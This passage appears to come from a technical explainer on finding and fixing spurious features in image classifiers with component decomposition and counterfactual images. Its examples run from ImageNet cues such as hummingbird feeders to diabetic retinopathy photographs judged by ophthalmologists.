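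Their method uses the same robust network but first divides each class into components. The network's last layer multiplies 2,048 activations by weights for class $k$ and adds up the products to get the logit. Neuhaus and colleagues collected these products for all training images of the class and applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of values that vary most from image to image. The logit then becomes a sum of contributions, one for each component $l$, plus a constant:

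$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l}\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)+\text{constant}$$

A component often corresponds to a subgroup of the training photographs. For "hummingbird", one of them picks out pictures with a bird feeder, which is visible in about 15 per cent of the training images. To see what a component responds to, the researchers started from a plain grey image $g$ and searched for the change that raises its contribution most:

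$$z=g+\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le 30}\alpha_l^{(k)}(g+\delta)$$

The search is nearly the same as the one for counterfactuals. It uses Auto-PGD with a fixed l2-budget and needs a robust network for the same reason, but it starts from a grey image, so the result is not a counterfactual of any photograph. The advantage of starting from grey is that everything in the finished picture must come from the search. For the hummingbird component, the search produced a feeder on the grey background but no bird.

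For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues made such pictures for the 128 components with the largest variance and kept the ten that the network most confidently assigned to the class. One of the researchers then looked at each picture beside the five training photographs in which the component was strongest, together with heat maps of the relevant regions. A component counted as spurious if the picture mainly showed something other than the class object, all five photographs contained that thing, and the heat maps lay mostly off the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. A second person checked the results, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

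Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed this with real photographs. They ranked nine million pictures from the OpenImages collection by the strength of a component and looked for ones that contained the feature but not the object. The robust network and three ordinary ones classified feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. The networks also classified some photographs of bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class. The photographs were unedited, so unnatural editing cannot explain the mistakes. Bender and colleagues' DiDAE, which ranks features by the decisions they flip, later found the graffiti cue for freight cars again, along with a second cue, a view along railway tracks.

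The researchers built a test set called Spurious ImageNet from 100 of the features, with 75 photographs for each that show the spurious feature but not the class itself. A network's score is the probability that it is more confident in the class on a real test image of that class than on one of these photographs. The robust ResNet-50 scored 63.0 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet did better, with 80.3 per cent for a large ConvNeXt and 85.0 for a vision transformer. Pretraining the transformer on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of the dataset in which feeders and eucalyptus have their own classes, raised its score to 91.7.

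A picture entered the test set only if at least two of four networks had already assigned it to the wrong class, so these scores do not measure how often a feeder in an ordinary photograph leads to a wrong answer. The robust network was one of the four, and its components were used to rank the candidate pictures, so its low score does not prove that robust networks rely more on spurious features than ordinary ones.

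The same decomposition offers a cheap repair, which Neuhaus and colleagues call SpuFix. It subtracts the positive contributions of the spurious components $S_k$ from the logit:

$$f_k^{\text{fixed}}(x)=f_k(x)-\sum_{l\in S_k}\max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),0\}$$

This raised the robust network's score to 76.3 per cent and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points. The test somewhat favours the repair, because the pictures were chosen for high values of the components that the repair removes. To repair other networks, the researchers looked for the direction in each network's features that varies most closely with the spurious component. A second robust ResNet-50 gained about as much as the first, but the ordinary transformer improved only from 85.0 to 85.9 per cent. Robust networks are evidently much better for finding these features than for removing them from ordinary networks.

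### Repairing a classifier with counterfactuals

Retraining is a more thorough repair, and counterfactuals can supply the training images. In counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), an algorithm makes counterfactuals of the training photographs and a teacher judges each one. If the classifier now predicts "smiling" because the search darkened a watermark without changing the mouth, the teacher labels the person as still not smiling, and the image joins the training data under its old label. Adversarial training does much the same with imperceptible changes. Because CFKD's changes are visible, they can alter the true class, so it needs a teacher who can tell whether they have.

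Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared CFKD with four other repairs. They built small training sets of 1,000 images in which a spurious cue accompanies the class in 98 per cent of cases, either in both classes or in only one. A ninth setting used photographs of ovarian follicles, whose size is naturally linked to their stage of growth. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and cue, so a network that relies only on the cue scores about 50 per cent. Group DRO, a standard method, gives more weight to combinations on which the network does badly. RR-ClArC penalises the network's internal sensitivity to the cue.

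| Task and spurious cue | Uncorrected | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background (both classes) | 51.1% | 61.3% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; watermark (both classes) | 51.3% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; sex (one class) | 76.2% | 77.2% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Tumour tissue; hospital's stain colour (both classes) | 55.3% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
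| Tumour tissue; hospital's stain colour (one class) | 75.4% | 81.0% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Follicle stage; size | 72.5% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first in six of the nine settings and second in two. The other four methods also need labels showing which images contain the cue. When Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels by clustering saliency maps, they succeeded reliably only for the plain squares. In the smiling task with the cue in both classes, only 20 per cent of the images they assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. For blond hair they got no usable labels. Counterfactuals therefore have an advantage when nobody knows the cue beforehand.

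However, the comparison favours CFKD in two ways. Bender is also the lead author of CFKD and of SCE, the counterfactual method it uses, so this is not an independent replication. The teacher was also a second network rather than a person, trained on data without the spurious link. That data included many examples of the rare combinations, while the other methods had only a handful. A human teacher would have similar knowledge, but would have to judge four counterfactuals for each of a thousand images.

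On the tumour images with the cue in only one class, CFKD did not improve average accuracy, and accuracy on the worst combination fell from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent. Delzer and Bender examined the counterfactuals and could not find the fault. The pictures looked like plausible tissue, and some changes affected the cells while others affected the stain. It would probably take a pathologist to say whether the changes make sense. Finding a classifier's faults from medical counterfactuals depends on a viewer who knows the disease, whereas an ImageNet user can see at once that an apple should have no writing on it.

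### Diabetic retinopathy

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Its signs include small bleeds, bulges in the vessels and yellowish deposits. Experts can outline these signs in photographs of the back of the eye, so counterfactuals can be compared with the outlines. *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images* (Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison for classifiers that separate healthy eyes from eyes with at least moderate disease.

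Their robust network lost far too much accuracy for use in a clinic, so they averaged its output with that of an ordinary network:

$$\hat p(x)=\tfrac12\big(\hat p_{\text{ordinary}}(x)+\hat p_{\text{robust}}(x)\big)$$

They tested the result on held-out images from the Kaggle collection used for training and on Messidor, a separate set. To compare explanations, they mapped the pixels that changed most between each photograph and its l1.5-counterfactual. They then measured how well this map, and the maps from two saliency methods, matched the lesions that experts had outlined in 41 photographs. The measure is again intersection over union.

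| | Ordinary | Robust | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Kaggle | 89.5% | 78.4% | 89.7% |
| Accuracy, Messidor | 89.5% | 66.1% | 87.9% |
| Robust accuracy, Kaggle, l2-radius 0.1 | 15.2% | 66.6% | 19.4% |
| Overlap with lesions: Guided Backprop | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Overlap with lesions: Integrated Gradients | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Overlap with lesions: counterfactual | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

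The averaged classifier is almost as accurate as the ordinary one, and its maps match the lesions as well as the robust one's do. However, the counterfactuals locate disease no better than the saliency methods, and none of the three does well. If the two regions were the same size, an overlap of 0.13 would mean that they share less than a quarter of their area. The counterfactuals also show how the eye would have to change. Strengthening the evidence for disease made existing lesions more pronounced and added new ones, while moving towards "healthy" smoothed over the main lesions.

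One classifier gives good counterfactuals despite a robust accuracy of only 19.4 per cent, because it averages the confidence of an ordinary half and a robust half. Noise that raises the ordinary half's confidence to 100 per cent brings the average to about 50 per cent, which can be enough to flip a decision but not to make the classifier confident. For an average of 99 per cent, each half must reach at least 98 per cent, and the robust half does so only when the image changes visibly.

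By the same reasoning, the search could raise the ordinary network's confidence with noise and the robust network's with lesions, and the image would then reveal little about the ordinary network. The overlap scores are consistent with this, since they are identical for the robust network and the average. One could test it by restoring the original pixels wherever a lesion has appeared and checking whether the ordinary network's confidence falls.

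In these counterfactuals, the search often covered the lesions with artificial blood vessels to make a diseased eye look healthy. A developer would be interested in such a large classifier error, but the pictures are no use for teaching students or explaining a diagnosis to a patient.

### Ophthalmologists as judges

Ilanchezian and colleagues replaced the pixel search with DVCE, the diffusion method in which a robust classifier helps an ordinary one, and asked specialists to judge the results. In the first study, six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers who work with eye images saw two real photographs and one generated image at a time and had to pick out the generated one. They picked out the diffusion images 36.3 per cent of the time, barely above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The ophthalmologists spotted 90.4 per cent of the older counterfactuals, made by pixel search, and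 the researchers spotted 80.6 per cent. With cross-sectional scans of the retina, the specialists identified the diffusion images more often than chance.

The second study tested whether the changes were medically meaningful. Five ophthalmologists graded 20 real photographs and 20 counterfactuals as healthy or diseased, without knowing the classifier's predictions. Their answers matched the dataset's label for 81 per cent of the real photographs and the intended class for 78 per cent of the counterfactuals. The lesions that the method adds to healthy eyes therefore look like the disease to doctors, and diseased eyes mostly look healthy after it removes their lesions.

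The close agreement is less certain than it sounds, because with 200 judgements the confidence interval for the counterfactual rate extends down to about 64 per cent. Ilanchezian and colleagues also chose counterfactuals that more than five participants in the first study had taken for real, so the result holds for the most convincing images and not for a typical one. Some of the authors took part in the first study, and one of them took part in the second.

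These studies also do not test whether the pictures explain the classifier. An ophthalmologist who recognises a bleed confirms that it looks like a bleed, but the ordinary classifier might still depend on something else. A more conclusive test, like the one with the watermark, would be to take real photographs in which an expert has marked the lesions, remove the lesions one kind at a time, and see which removals change the ordinary classifier's answer.

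A separate question is whether such pictures help doctors make better decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review covering all types of explanation, found improved diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies that measured effects on decisions, and no significant change in accuracy in four. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* compared counterfactuals with two other types and found that all three increased clinicians' trust and understanding, but it used patient records instead of images.

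A more useful study would show doctors a classifier's diagnoses, some of them wrong, with and without counterfactual images, and count how many errors the doctors catch. The chest X-ray experiment by Mertes and colleagues came close, but hardly any of its participants had medical experience.
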